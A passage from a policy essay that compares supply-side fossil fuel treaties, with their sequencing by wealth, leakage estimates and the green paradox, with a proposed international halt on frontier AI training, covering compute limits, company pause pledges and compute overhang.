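New Zealand's law was less durable than Denmark's political agreement. This is probably because Denmark's main opposition party had joined the agreement, and by convention Danish parties change such deals only together or give notice before an election. When that party entered government in 2022, it inherited a policy it had helped to make. A government that wants its commitment to last should therefore try to get its likely successor to join, even if that means accepting a weaker policy.

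Repealing a ban does not undo all of its effects, because investors remember it. New Zealand's government set aside NZ$200 million to take stakes in new gas fields, partly to reassure companies that feared another ban.

### Do endorsements by non-producers matter?

Critics can reasonably say that a government with no oil is asking others to make sacrifices. Its endorsement does not change world production, and it may help politicians look active without giving anything up. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative describes endorsements by cities, parliamentarians and other non-national supporters as a way to "signal their support".

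Rafalowicz, the Initiative's director, told the International Bar Association that a new agreement can affect even countries outside it, because they may feel pressure to behave as other states do or may face changes in their markets. On this view, the islands are creating a norm that will later make drilling harder to defend.

The three producers here offer little support for that view. Each limited licensing before it joined an international group committed to doing so, and New Zealand and Colombia reversed course while the treaty bloc was growing. But three cases can't rule out a slower effect. Political norms may take decades to form, and governments seldom admit to acting under pressure from smaller countries.

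The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative cites the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as proof that first movers can change politics. That treaty grew out of conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people, and 159 states supported a joint statement on those effects in 2015. Then 122 states voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, and just over 70 had ratified or acceded to it by late 2025. Support shrank as the commitment became more demanding, even though nearly all of these states had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

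None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban treaty. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025. A few NATO countries, including Germany, Norway and Belgium, sent observers to the treaty members' first meeting in 2022. No NATO country attended the third in 2025, after Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear protection seem more valuable.

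Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty can point to effects outside governments. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and internationally. The treaty also forbids members to help anyone build nuclear weapons or to host another country's, so a state without nuclear weapons can still give something up by joining, such as the money and protection that come with hosting an ally's weapons.

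Landmines are a better example for the Initiative. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it almost entirely stopped using them for decades. But it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Poland, Finland and the Baltic states began leaving the treaty in 2025. Norms can restrain countries that haven't joined a treaty, but they tend to weaken when a government feels threatened, which is also when it would most want a more capable AI model.

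### An AI halt without the AI producers

If a hundred countries without a frontier AI company prohibited training above an agreed limit, no frontier developer would have to cancel its next training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Even if every other country joined, the agreement would cover only about a tenth of that computing power.

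Some of these countries could still make promises about hosting that require a sacrifice. OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, enough to power several hundred thousand H100 chips. If the United Arab Emirates allowed the site to run existing models but refused to host frontier training, it would give up investment and influence. OpenAI could train elsewhere, but would first have to find the power and the space. A country that nobody had asked to host a large cluster would lose nothing by making the same promise.

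Large customers could also refuse to buy models trained above the limit. This would leave today's models in use and reduce the income a company could expect from its next model. India would matter because Sam Altman has called it OpenAI's second-largest market. But Indian companies would then have to compete with foreign ones using better models, so a government would need to be quite worried before it tried this.

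The wider effect on norms would probably be slow. AI campaigners are warning about a disaster that has not happened, so they cannot point to an event like Hiroshima, as campaigners against nuclear weapons could. If Miotti is right that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, a norm that takes decades to influence producers would come too late.

### What a costly step on AI would look like

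The table sets a cheap gesture beside a possible costly step for four governments that matter more.

| Government | Cheap gesture | Costly step | How a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sign a statement on severe risks | Prohibit its own companies from training above a limit | Repeal the law, grant waivers or stop enforcing it |
| China | Call for international cooperation | Stop large runs and let foreign inspectors check the clusters | Expel the inspectors |
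| United Kingdom | Host a summit | Prohibit large runs in Britain and on public supercomputers | Pass a new law or change the supercomputers' rules |
| Netherlands | Endorse a halt | License chip-making machines only if the chips go to monitored data centres | Change the licensing policy |

An American law would pass the test on output and income, because it would stop training runs that companies have planned and bought chips for. An executive order could impose some limits faster, but a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day in office. Support from both parties would matter more than strict penalties, because a modest limit negotiated by Republicans and Democrats might outlast a ban that passed by a few votes.

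China is harder to judge, because outsiders may not see an instruction to its companies or notice when officials withdraw it. Inspectors would make the commitment visible, and also a bigger sacrifice, since a rival government would learn about China's data centres.

Britain could start with the machines it pays for. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. At the rate MIRI assumes, they could reach its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two days. The government could ban runs that large on its own authority, but it would give up little by doing so unless researchers had been planning one.

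The Dutch government would put more money at risk. ASML earned about €8 billion in 2024 from its most advanced machines. Most of any loss would fall on ASML and its suppliers, giving them strong reason to lobby the next government. Payments from other members of an agreement might help, if the Dutch trusted that the payments would continue.

### How quickly a halt could come undone

A temporary ban on oil licences has a lasting effect because oil companies can't quickly make up the lost time. If New Zealand's ban delayed exploration by seven years, new fields will also be delayed by about seven years. AI developers could catch up much faster, because their chips would still be in place.

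Better algorithms would shorten the delay further. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft relies on, the compute needed for a given capability falls 81-fold in four years:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

If research continued at its old pace, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train when a halt began would take only slightly more than MIRI's limit by the end of one presidential term. Isambard-AI could train it in less than three days. But research would probably slow if companies could no longer test ideas at scale.

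The years gained might be valuable if safety researchers used them well. But a government planning a halt should expect its successor to be able to end it almost immediately, and a rival that fears this may refuse to halt at all. Colombia's reversal mainly affects its own future output, but an American reversal could end every other member's commitment.

### Companies' promises to pause

Companies control training more directly than any government, so their promises could in principle do a lot to limit it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. Each company chooses its own threshold and largely judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

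Such a promise barely constrains a company until the condition is met, and by then the company has a strong reason to change the terms. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

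Anthropic gave something up when it withheld Mythos from wide release. But it had already trained the model, so it showed restraint in selling AI rather than in producing it.

California's 2025 law gives safety plans some legal force, because a large developer must follow the plan it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could make a stronger commitment by naming a test result that would trigger a pause in training, letting an outside evaluator run the test, and agreeing to pay a very large sum if it kept training anyway.

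Other promises depend on what rivals do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. This requires nothing of him while they refuse, and no company can meet the condition alone. A government could build on this promise by writing a law that takes effect only when the other countries developing frontier AI pass one too, then asking Hassabis and his competitors to support it in public.

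## Deciding which producers should stop first

Governments that promise to stop if all the others do must still agree on the order. Supporters of the fossil fuel treaty want rich producers to stop first, and researchers have used that idea to propose end dates for each group of countries. The same principles give a fairly clear order for AI, but the country that would stop first has a reason to refuse that Norway and Canada don't.

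### Responsibility, wealth, dependence and cost

Negotiators could rank producers by past extraction, wealth, dependence on fossil fuel income, or extraction cost. Muttitt and Kartha (2020), in *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction*, rely mainly on wealth and dependence. They argue that extraction should fall fastest where stopping would do the least social harm, and that those best able to pay should bear the costs. Their other principles are to cut extraction at a pace consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, support workers and communities, and give priority to closing sites that harm local people.

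How fast a country can stop producing fossil fuels depends on how much it relies on them for revenue and jobs, as well as on its wealth. Canada and Oman had similar incomes per person, but oil supplied more than 70% of Oman's public revenue and a negligible share of Canada's. Germany's 15,000 coal miners made up 0.03% of its workforce, while China's 5.2 million made up 0.6%. If both countries can move the same share of their workforce into new jobs each year, China needs twenty times as long.

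Past extraction is an even worse guide. When Muttitt and Kartha wrote, Chad had produced oil for fifteen years and Mozambique was only starting, so Chad had more responsibility. But oil paid for a quarter of Chad's budget, so stopping would have hurt it more. Foreign companies and their customers have also taken much of the benefit from extraction in poor countries. Muttitt and Kartha would still keep some idea of responsibility, to distinguish countries that limit drilling from those that continue it.

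Ranking producers by cost would leave the decision to the market, and the most expensive fields would close first. This would keep energy cheap, which matters most to poor households because they spend the largest share of their income on it. But the price of oil doesn't include the cost of retraining drillers or replacing the tax revenue that paid for schools.

Pye, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *An equitable redistribution of unburnable carbon*, used a model of the world's energy system to study how production could be moved to poorer countries. They simulated heavy taxes on extraction in the most developed countries, lower taxes in a middle group, and none in the least developed. Shifting much gas production required taxes of $188 to $375 per tonne of carbon dioxide on the middle group by 2050. The least developed countries gained little before 2040, and higher fuel costs hurt those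 that import their energy. These results are a good argument against encouraging poor countries to open expensive new fields, but a weaker one against letting them close existing fields more slowly, as Muttitt and Kartha propose.

### An end date for each group of countries

IISD commissioned the best-known set of dates, which Calverley and Anderson (2022) published in *Phaseout Pathways for Fossil Fuel Production Within Paris-compliant Carbon Budgets*. Their main scenario gives the world an even chance of staying within 1.5°C:

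1. They estimated that the world could emit another 361 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2022, without counting on technology to remove any from the air.
2. They set aside enough of this for coal production to end by 2030 in developed countries and by 2040 in developing ones.
3. They divided the rest among 88 oil and gas producers according to their output in 2018. This gave each country 9.9 years of production at that rate.
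4. They ranked the countries by income per person after subtracting the share of the economy that comes from oil and gas, and sorted them into five groups.
5. They moved about a fifth of the two richest groups' allowance to the other three. The richest group was left with 6.6 years of production and the poorest had 15.9.
6. They drew a gradual decline for each group and treated production as over once it fell to 5% of the 2018 level.

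| Group | Examples | Share of output in 2018 | Cut by 2030 | End year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (richest without oil and gas) | United States, Canada, Norway, Qatar | 35% | 74% | 2034 |
| 2 | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | 30% | 43% | 2039 |
| 3 | China, Brazil, Mexico, Oman | 11% | 28% | 2043 |
| 4 | Iran, Indonesia, Algeria | 13% | 18% | 2045 |
| 5 (poorest) | Iraq, Nigeria, Angola, India | 11% | 14% | 2050 |

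The dates depend heavily on the target. For a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the richest group would have to stop producing by 2031 and the poorest by 2042. For an even chance of 1.7°C, the deadlines would be 2045 and 2062.

Calverley and Anderson made a judgement in setting the transfer between groups at a fifth. They chose that size after discussions with IISD and campaign groups, because a larger transfer would have required the richest countries to stop producing almost at once. Their ranking is also harsh on some countries that depend on oil and gas. Oil and gas made up 40% of Qatar's economy, but Qatar has the same deadline as Germany because the other 60% was still enough to make it rich. Much of that 60% probably depends on oil and gas money too, since builders and shopkeepers serve people who earn it.

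The dates are now more useful as a ranking than as a timetable. The richest group should have started cutting in 2022, but the United States has raised its oil output since then. Even Denmark, a core member of BOGA, plans to stop only in 2050, sixteen years after its group's deadline. The world has also used up much of the carbon budget, so meeting these deadlines would no longer give an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

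### Norway and Angola

The ranking is easiest to follow with two countries. In 2019 Norway's income was $65,905 per person, adjusted for local prices, and oil and gas supplied 14% of its economy. Angola's income was $7,346, and oil and gas supplied half. Without them, the figures are:

Norway: 65,905 × (1 − 0.14) ≈ $56,700

Angola: 7,346 × (1 − 0.50) ≈ $3,700

By this measure Norway has about fifteen times Angola's capacity to manage without oil and gas, so it should stop in 2034 and Angola in 2050. Norway produced about two and a half times as much as Angola in 2018. If both followed their groups' paths, Angola would be producing more than Norway by 2030.

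If the fields that cost the most to run close first, the countries that can least afford to stop producing may have to stop before richer ones. Suppose a Norwegian field costs $15 a barrel to run and a deepwater Angolan field costs $30. If demand falls and the oil price drops to $25, the Angolan field closes and the Norwegian one stays open.

I chose these costs only for illustration, and other pairs would give a different result.

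Without its oil, Iraq would be about as poor as Angola, but it has some of the cheapest oil in the world. Canada is rich, and its oil sands are expensive. Cost and fairness therefore both suggest that Canada should stop before Iraq. Pye and colleagues mention a proposal to begin with such cases, where nobody has to choose between the two principles.

### Unstable oil states and the dispute over who pays

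Even 2050 may be too soon for a country like Angola to stop producing oil. Indonesia took thirty years to cut oil's share of its exports from 50% to about 15%, and Muttitt and Kartha count it as a relative success. Over the same period, Saudi Arabia's share fell from 95% to 85%, although diversifying was a priority throughout.

E3G's *Playing the oil endgame*, a think tank report published in September 2026, warns that falling oil and gas revenue could lead to unrest, debt distress and migration. Oil and gas supply more than 40% of government revenue in 17 countries, and E3G expects world oil demand to peak between 2030 and 2035. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) also lists conflict as a risk, and Investor.bg's *Експерти* names Nigeria, Iran, Angola and Algeria among the countries that would suffer most. In Algeria, according to Muttitt and Kartha, the industry employed about 3% of workers, but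 its taxes paid the salaries of another 14%.

These warnings are not a case against a treaty, because E3G expects demand to fall anyway and blames the harm more on a disorderly decline than on a fast one. A planned limit on supply might even help poorer countries for a while by keeping up the price of the oil they still sold.

Governments disagree about who should pay for the transition. Muttitt and Kartha would charge the richest countries, including Qatar. *A Fair Fossil Fuel Phase-Out Is Feasible* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to past emissions and argues that rich, high-emitting states have a legal duty to pay. The 1992 climate convention assigns that duty to a list of developed countries that leaves out China and the Gulf states, and the listed countries increasingly object to paying alone.

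Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that developing countries other than China will need $2.4 trillion a year in climate investment by 2030, of which only about $40 billion would go directly to a just transition. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative suggests raising money through Special Drawing Rights, reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund can create and that governments used during the Covid pandemic.

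Ecuador once offered to leave its Yasuní-ITT oil field untouched if other countries paid half the value of the oil. The plan failed, partly because some donors feared that other exporters would ask for the same. Money also can't replace the time producers need to diversify, since oil states have generally not diversified faster in years when they had more to spend.

### The same principles applied to AI

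Whether judged by responsibility or wealth, the leading American companies and their government would stop first, followed by China, which has much less computing power. Responsibility is also easier to assign for AI than for oil, because the leading developers are mostly based in the countries that profit from them.

Economic dependence matters much less in AI than in oil. No government relies on revenue from future training runs to pay its teachers, so there is little reason to give anyone decades to stop. Those who would lose most are investors, AI researchers and chip exporters such as Taiwan, and most of them are well off. Giving dependent producers more time would mostly protect the leaders in AI, whereas in oil it protects many poor countries.

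Production cost doesn't help decide which AI developers should stop first. Letting the cheapest producer continue makes sense for oil if the world still needs some, but not for AI if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing. How careful a developer is matters more.

### Passing the lead to a less careful rival

The strongest objection to making the leader stop first is that its rivals may be more reckless. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If American companies stopped alone, Chinese developers might soon have the most capable models, and if they took fewer precautions, the halt would have made the world less safe. Anthropic made a similar argument about its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

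Oil and gas offer only a weak parallel. If Norway closed its gas fields and Russia sold more, Europe might depend on a hostile supplier and Russia could spend the income on its army. But burning Russian gas does roughly the same damage to the climate as burning Norwegian gas, and selling the most gas doesn't give a country a decisive advantage over everyone else, the way superintelligence might.

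The objection has weaknesses too. Chinese officials can use it as easily as American ones, by pointing to the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that American companies are the careless ones. If both governments accept it, neither will ever stop. Also, a company that is six months ahead could spend up to six months on safety research without losing the lead, if it has judged the gap correctly. The objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite halt by one country than against a brief pause or a joint halt.

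A national government can avoid the problem by making all its companies stop on the same day, but no authority can do that for the United States and China.

### Three possible sequences

The leader could stop first, everyone could stop at once, or governments could agree on a common ceiling that only the leader has already reached.

| Sequence | United States | China | Countries with no frontier model |
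|---|---|---|---|
| Leader first | Stop while China continues | Promise to stop by a later date | Little at first |
| All at once | Stop and admit inspectors | Stop while still behind and admit inspectors | Give up trying to build a frontier model |
| Common ceiling | Stop increasing the size of training runs while others catch up | Accept a limit it has not yet reached | Accept the same limit and inspection of any large clusters |

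Requiring the leader to stop first is the option closest to the fossil fuel proposals, but American politicians have rejected a climate treaty built that way. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that set new limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, set limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. An AI treaty that let China keep training after the United States stopped would probably meet even more opposition, because the Senate would see a military risk as well as an economic one.

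Having the United States and China stop at the same time best addresses each country's fear that the other will keep going. MIRI's draft would have this effect, because its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below what both American and Chinese companies have already used. But China would have to stop while behind, and each government would need to trust the inspections enough to believe that the other had stopped.

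A ceiling would be easier for China to accept. If governments set it at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, a developer whose largest run was the size of DeepSeek-V3 could use more than 150 times as much compute before reaching it. The Montreal Protocol is a partial precedent because it let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main ozone-damaging chemicals.

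The delay was tolerable because a little extra use did only a little extra harm. With AI, a ceiling that high would allow more companies to build models as powerful as today's, and some might handle them badly. The ceiling might not hold back the leaders either, since better algorithms would let them train stronger models within the same limit. If governments lowered the limit to compensate, late developers would have less room to catch up.

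### The complaint of late developers

Countries that hoped to build their own frontier models could object that a halt would make the leaders' advantage permanent. Earlier arms treaties caused similar grievances. The NPT lets only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep nuclear weapons. India refused to join, and Indian officials called it "nuclear apartheid". The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three large warships for every five that Britain and the United States each had, and Japan withdrew in 1936.

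Supporters of a halt can reply that the leaders would have to stop too. Without a halt, most countries would probably fall further behind, so a freeze might leave them better off. This argument is fairly convincing for Kenya, which has no realistic prospect of training a frontier model soon, but less so for France or the United Arab Emirates, whose developers might think they can close the gap.

Another reply is that a country can benefit from AI without training the best model. Muttitt and Kartha similarly argue that new oil projects, which often last 30 or 40 years, are a poor way out of poverty if the world is about to stop buying oil. Anyone can already download capable open models, and a treaty could guarantee access to other models. But this would not satisfy a government that wants its own model for defence.

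Some would argue that a superintelligence that escaped control would harm latecomers too. A government that doubts the danger will think this argument conveniently favors the countries already ahead.

The leaders could make a better offer by agreeing to a fixed date for retiring their most powerful models or sharing them with other members. The date matters because the NPT set no deadline for disarmament, and more than fifty years later the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

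## Checking whether others would cancel out the halt

When the first producers stop, others may expand and cancel part of the cut. Economists can estimate this leakage for oil from how buyers and rival producers react to prices. For AI, it is more useful to estimate how long developers outside the halt would take to catch up.

### When one country withholds oil

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day at $70 each, and one country withholds 5 million of them. The price then rises until the market balances again:

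1. For each 1% rise in the price, buyers use d% less oil and other producers supply s% more.
2. If the price rises by p%, buyers use about d × p million barrels less and other producers sell about s × p million more.
3. These two responses have to make up for the missing 5 million barrels, so (d + s) × p = 5.
4. World oil use falls only by the buyers' part, d × p. The share of the original cut that survives is therefore:

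d ÷ (d + s)

If d is 0.4 and s is 0.6, the price rises by 5% to $73.50. Buyers use 2 million fewer barrels and other producers sell 3 million more, so 40% of the cut remains. The formula is an approximation that works for small cuts.

Cuts in demand leak too. If a country used 5 million fewer barrels, the price would fall by 5%. Other buyers would take 2 million of those barrels, so 60% of the cut would remain. With these numbers, governments would do better to limit demand than supply. If d is larger than s, as Green and Denniss expected for coal, they would do better to limit supply.

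The Willow oil project in Alaska should produce 576 million barrels over 30 years, which would release 239 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *Would limiting US fossil fuel production actually help climate change*, an explainer from EPIC, a University of Chicago institute. If 40% of a cut remains after other producers raise their output, blocking Willow would have prevented about 96 million tonnes of emissions, which is still a lot for one decision.

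### Published estimates

Realistic values for d and s are hard to find. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (2026), Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues studied 84 changes to oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Many oil companies work in several countries, so the researchers could compare how the same company behaved under different taxes. When a country raised its tax by one percentage point, companies cut exploration spending there by 2.6%. They kept pumping from existing conventional wells as before, but producers of shale oil and other unconventional oil also cut output.

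Ahlvik and colleagues then modelled an additional production tax of 20 percentage points. If every country adopted it, annual emissions from oil would be 5–7% lower in the first five years and 9–20% lower by the end of the century. If only the mostly rich members of the OECD adopted it, producers elsewhere would cancel 16–37% of the cut in the first five years and 58–82% by the end of the century. Over the whole period, they would cancel 47–73% of the cut, leaving about a quarter to a half of it.

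Leakage grows because outsiders need years to find and develop new fields. The figures are given as ranges because of uncertainty about buyers. The lower leakage figures use a d of 0.5, and the higher ones use 0.2. The researchers think they may have overestimated leakage, partly because their model leaves out people's growing ability to switch to other kinds of energy.

An older estimate is somewhat more favourable to supply limits. In 2014 Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute studied Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada to the United States. They calculated that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world oil use by 0.6 barrels, which implies leakage of 40%.

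Limiting supply may still be a country's best option when leakage is heavy, because the alternatives may leak as much or cost more. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2017) looked for the cheapest way for Norway to reduce world emissions through action at home, allowing for leakage from cuts in both supply and demand. It concluded that most of the reduction should come from producing less oil. One likely reason is that Norway already gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, which leaves fewer cheap ways to burn less fuel.

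### The green paradox

Leakage can also happen over time. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that a government that announces stricter climate policy for the future may raise emissions now, an effect known as the green paradox. Suppose the owner of an oil field can make a profit of $30 a barrel today or $45 in ten years. At 3% interest, $30 grows to about $40 in that time, so the owner waits. If a government announces a tax that will reduce the later profit to $35, the owner would make more by selling now.

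Sinn was mainly concerned with policies that reduce future demand. A future limit on supply gives producers outside the agreement the opposite incentive, to sell later, because they can expect higher prices once the members stop producing. *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* (Hagem and Storrøsten, 2019) shows that credibly announcing such a limit delays emissions in countries outside the agreement. Producers inside it might still rush to sell before the deadline.

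Prices do seem to react as Sinn expected. Norman and Schlenker's *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024) compares oil prices with betting-market odds on the climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. Oil prices fell when the bill's odds improved, and the researchers estimated that its passage would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%.

Whether producers can act on the incentive is less clear. In 1990 the United States announced limits on sulphur pollution from power stations that would start five years later. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf found in 2014 that coal prices fell after the announcement, but they saw no clear evidence that power stations burned more high-sulphur coal. Oil companies also have to pay for new wells before they can pump faster, and they have less reason to drill if they expect demand to fall. The economist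 Ryan Kellogg modelled both the rush to sell and the loss of investment in *The End of Oil* (2024). Under the best-supported assumptions, the loss of investment had the larger effect. Ahlvik and colleagues' results fit this, since companies changed how much they explored but not how fast they pumped from existing conventional wells.

A fossil fuel treaty with a distant deadline could still cause a rush to extract where producers can expand quickly, as with shale oil. But this risk, known as the green paradox, is a better argument for ending new licences promptly than for continuing to issue them.

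### Buying deposits and balancing the treaty

Bård Harstad proposed a remedy for leakage in *Buy Coal!* (2012). Countries that want to limit extraction would buy deposits in countries that don't, and leave them in the ground. They would choose deposits barely worth mining, which should sell cheaply because the owners expect little profit from them. The selling countries would then have only deposits that they would mine anyway, so a slightly higher price would bring no extra supply. In the formula, s falls to zero, so extra extraction elsewhere offsets none of the cut.

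Buyers would struggle to tell which deposits are barely worth mining. Owners could threaten to mine deposits they had never intended to touch, and a later government could take a deposit back. In *Supply-Side crediting for accelerated decarbonization*, Mehling (2023) proposes a related scheme that would create credits for decommissioning fossil fuel reserves, so that owners earned income from leaving them unused. Ecuador failed to find enough donors for Yasuní, which suggests that either scheme would be hard to fund.

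Governments could also limit both supply and demand. In *The case for a supply side climate treaty*, Asheim and colleagues (2019) argue that limiting supply would make climate policy more acceptable to producers and could reduce the cost of the transition. They say these benefits don't require every producer to join, but accept that countries would still be tempted to leave the sacrifices to others.

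Asheim and Harstad (2026) return to this temptation in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*. They show that a treaty is most stable when it balances limits on supply and demand. If members only reduce their demand, fuel becomes cheaper, and a country that leaves the agreement can buy as much as it likes. Limiting supply too pushes the price back up. If the treaty limited supply alone, however, the high price would reward a producer that left.

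### Who gains when supply falls

The rise in price also means that the remaining producers earn more while buyers pay more for less oil, which has divided climate campaigners in 2026. In the example above, the remaining producers' sales rise from 95 million barrels a day at $70 to 98 million at $73.50. Their revenue increases by about $550 million a day, and buyers' total spending increases by about $200 million a day.

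Erickson examined this effect in *Environmental Research: Energy* in July 2026. The article found that restricting supply can raise the remaining suppliers' profits at the expense of households (Beer, *Fossil Fuel Phaseout. Cutting Off Demand. Every Strategy Needs to Deliver*, 2026). The article attracted attention because, according to Heatmap's *Should Climate Activists Keep Fighting Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* (2026), lawsuits against fossil fuel projects have cited Erickson more than any other researcher.

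The war in the Middle East provided a rough test. Corona (2026) reports in *They're making record profits, but oil companies still won't 'drill, baby, drill'* that the war took oil off the market and raised profits sharply, but companies kept the money instead of drilling more. When companies drill little, there is little leakage, but whoever still has oil to sell gains a lot. The companies may have expected the high prices to end with the war, though, and a lasting treaty would give them more reason to drill.

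The argument spread in November after *The Energy Mix*, a Canadian climate publication, reported it in *Climate Voices See Complications With Blocking New Oil and Gas* (McCarthy, 2026). Erickson told McCarthy that there was some justification for limiting supply but that the gains were smaller than campaigners claim. Erickson added that advocates should not wish away the economic and geopolitical effects. Tzeporah Berman of the Treaty Initiative replied that governments need to limit both supply and demand, and that "You can't phase something out by building more of it." Bruce Lourie, president of the Ivey Foundation, a Canadian charity, called supply-side campaigns ineffective and said the only way to reduce oil and gas production was to reduce demand, through electric cars, heat pumps and similar technology.

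In *Letter to Bill McKibben re*, an open letter about an American bill that would speed up permits for energy projects, Erickson (2026) still calls the case for blocking fossil fuel infrastructure coherent. But Erickson argues that a new pipeline need not carry oil or gas forever, and that the bill would also help builders of power lines, solar farms and wind farms, whose projects could put fossil fuel plants out of business sooner.

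The climate writer Genevieve Guenther (2026) had already objected to some readings of this work. She pointed out that, by Erickson's own account, supply limits raise profits when buyers have few alternatives, and that clean technology is now giving buyers alternatives. The leakage formula supports this. If d doubles to 0.8, the same cut of 5 million barrels raises the price by only 3.6%, and 57% of the cut remains after leakage. Buyers then pay about $40 million a day more in total, compared with $200 million before.

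Berman's position therefore holds up better than Lourie's, because measures to reduce demand make a supply limit work better and cost households less. But Erickson's warning matters for any government that wants to limit supply before its citizens have alternatives. A production tax would let such a government keep some of the money. In Ahlvik and colleagues' model of a tax only in OECD countries, governments everywhere gain, but so do oil producers outside the OECD.

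An AI halt could also enrich the companies it was meant to restrain. The owners of today's best models would be safe from better competitors and would no longer have to pay for the next large training run. They would still compete with each other and with free open models, so they probably couldn't raise prices as easily as oil producers can. Governments could tax the extra profits and use the money to pay for inspections or for other countries' access to AI.

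### How frontier training could move abroad

When a country withholds oil, the shortage raises the price, which encourages other producers to pump more. Developers outside an AI halt could offset part of it even if the price of AI never changed, because stopping frontier training frees up chips, engineers and investors' money that they can use. They could also sell their next model to customers who would otherwise have bought from the companies that stopped.

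Ahlvik and colleagues found no sign that oil companies shifted exploration to other countries when one country raised its tax. But an oil company can't move its oil fields, only its drilling crews, while an AI company can move nearly everything that makes it valuable. Investors can move their money in days and engineers can relocate in months. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. Some of them might move to China if their work became illegal in America, though many would have family or political reasons to stay.

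Chips and data centres are harder to move. A company that left the United States would need a new site with a large supply of power, and the members of an agreement could refuse it chips, as in MIRI's draft. If the members controlled the chip factories, they could keep outsiders' supply close to zero as long as outsiders couldn't make good chips themselves.

Members could also follow Harstad's approach and buy what outsiders need. They could outbid non-members for the fast memory that AI chips use, or hire researchers who might otherwise join a foreign developer. But while a coal deposit only has to be bought once, factories keep making more memory, so members would have to keep paying for as long as the halt lasted. Their orders would also encourage manufacturers to expand.

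A ban on selling models trained above the limit would help too because, by Asheim and Harstad's reasoning, a halt on training alone would leave a large reward for the first country to break it. The ban would be hard to enforce against a model that people could download for free.

### The rush before a halt and the jump after it

An announced halt would give AI developers a strong reason to hurry. Because MIRI's draft protects existing models, a company that finished a large training run the day before the halt took effect would have an advantage that no competitor could legally match.

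AI companies could hurry more easily than oil companies. An oil company has to drill new wells before it can pump much faster, but an AI company can reassign the chips it already has. If it raised the share used for its largest training run from a tenth to half, it could train a model with five times the compute in the same time. It would run fewer experiments and perhaps give customers slower service, but it could put up with that for a few months. It might also skip safety tests to meet the deadline.

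Buyers of AI hardware have rushed in this way before. China accounted for 8% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, as new Dutch export rules came into force. ASML attributed much of the increase to old orders it could finally fill, so stockpiling may explain only part of it. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter American controls. The United States restricted those chips two months later.

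Governments could reduce the rush by backdating the limit. Legislators sometimes apply a tax change from the day they announce it, so that nobody can gain by acting before the law passes. An AI agreement could likewise classify a model as new if its training ended after negotiations began. Developers would then know a rushed model might be illegal to use. Those who doubted the talks would succeed might still take the chance.

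The end of a halt could bring a sudden jump in the compute used to train frontier models. If governments stopped frontier training for four years but let the world's stock of AI chips double each year to serve ordinary users, companies would have sixteen times as many chips when the halt ended. They could then train a model with sixteen times the compute in the same time, even before counting better algorithms. AI researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. Without the halt, companies would probably have trained several models of intermediate size, giving other people time to find the models' faults and adapt.

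This may overstate the jump, because investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train a larger model. Governments could reduce the jump further by capping chip production, or by raising the limit in steps, perhaps doubling it each year. Gradual increases would help only if the halt ended as planned. If it collapsed in a dispute, every company with spare chips would have a reason to train the largest model it could before its rivals did.

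### How long outsiders would need to catch up

A fossil fuel agreement that loses 60% of its effect to leakage still keeps the other 40%, but an AI halt could fail as soon as one outsider trains a dangerous model. Until then, the halt delays the danger, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the outsiders are.

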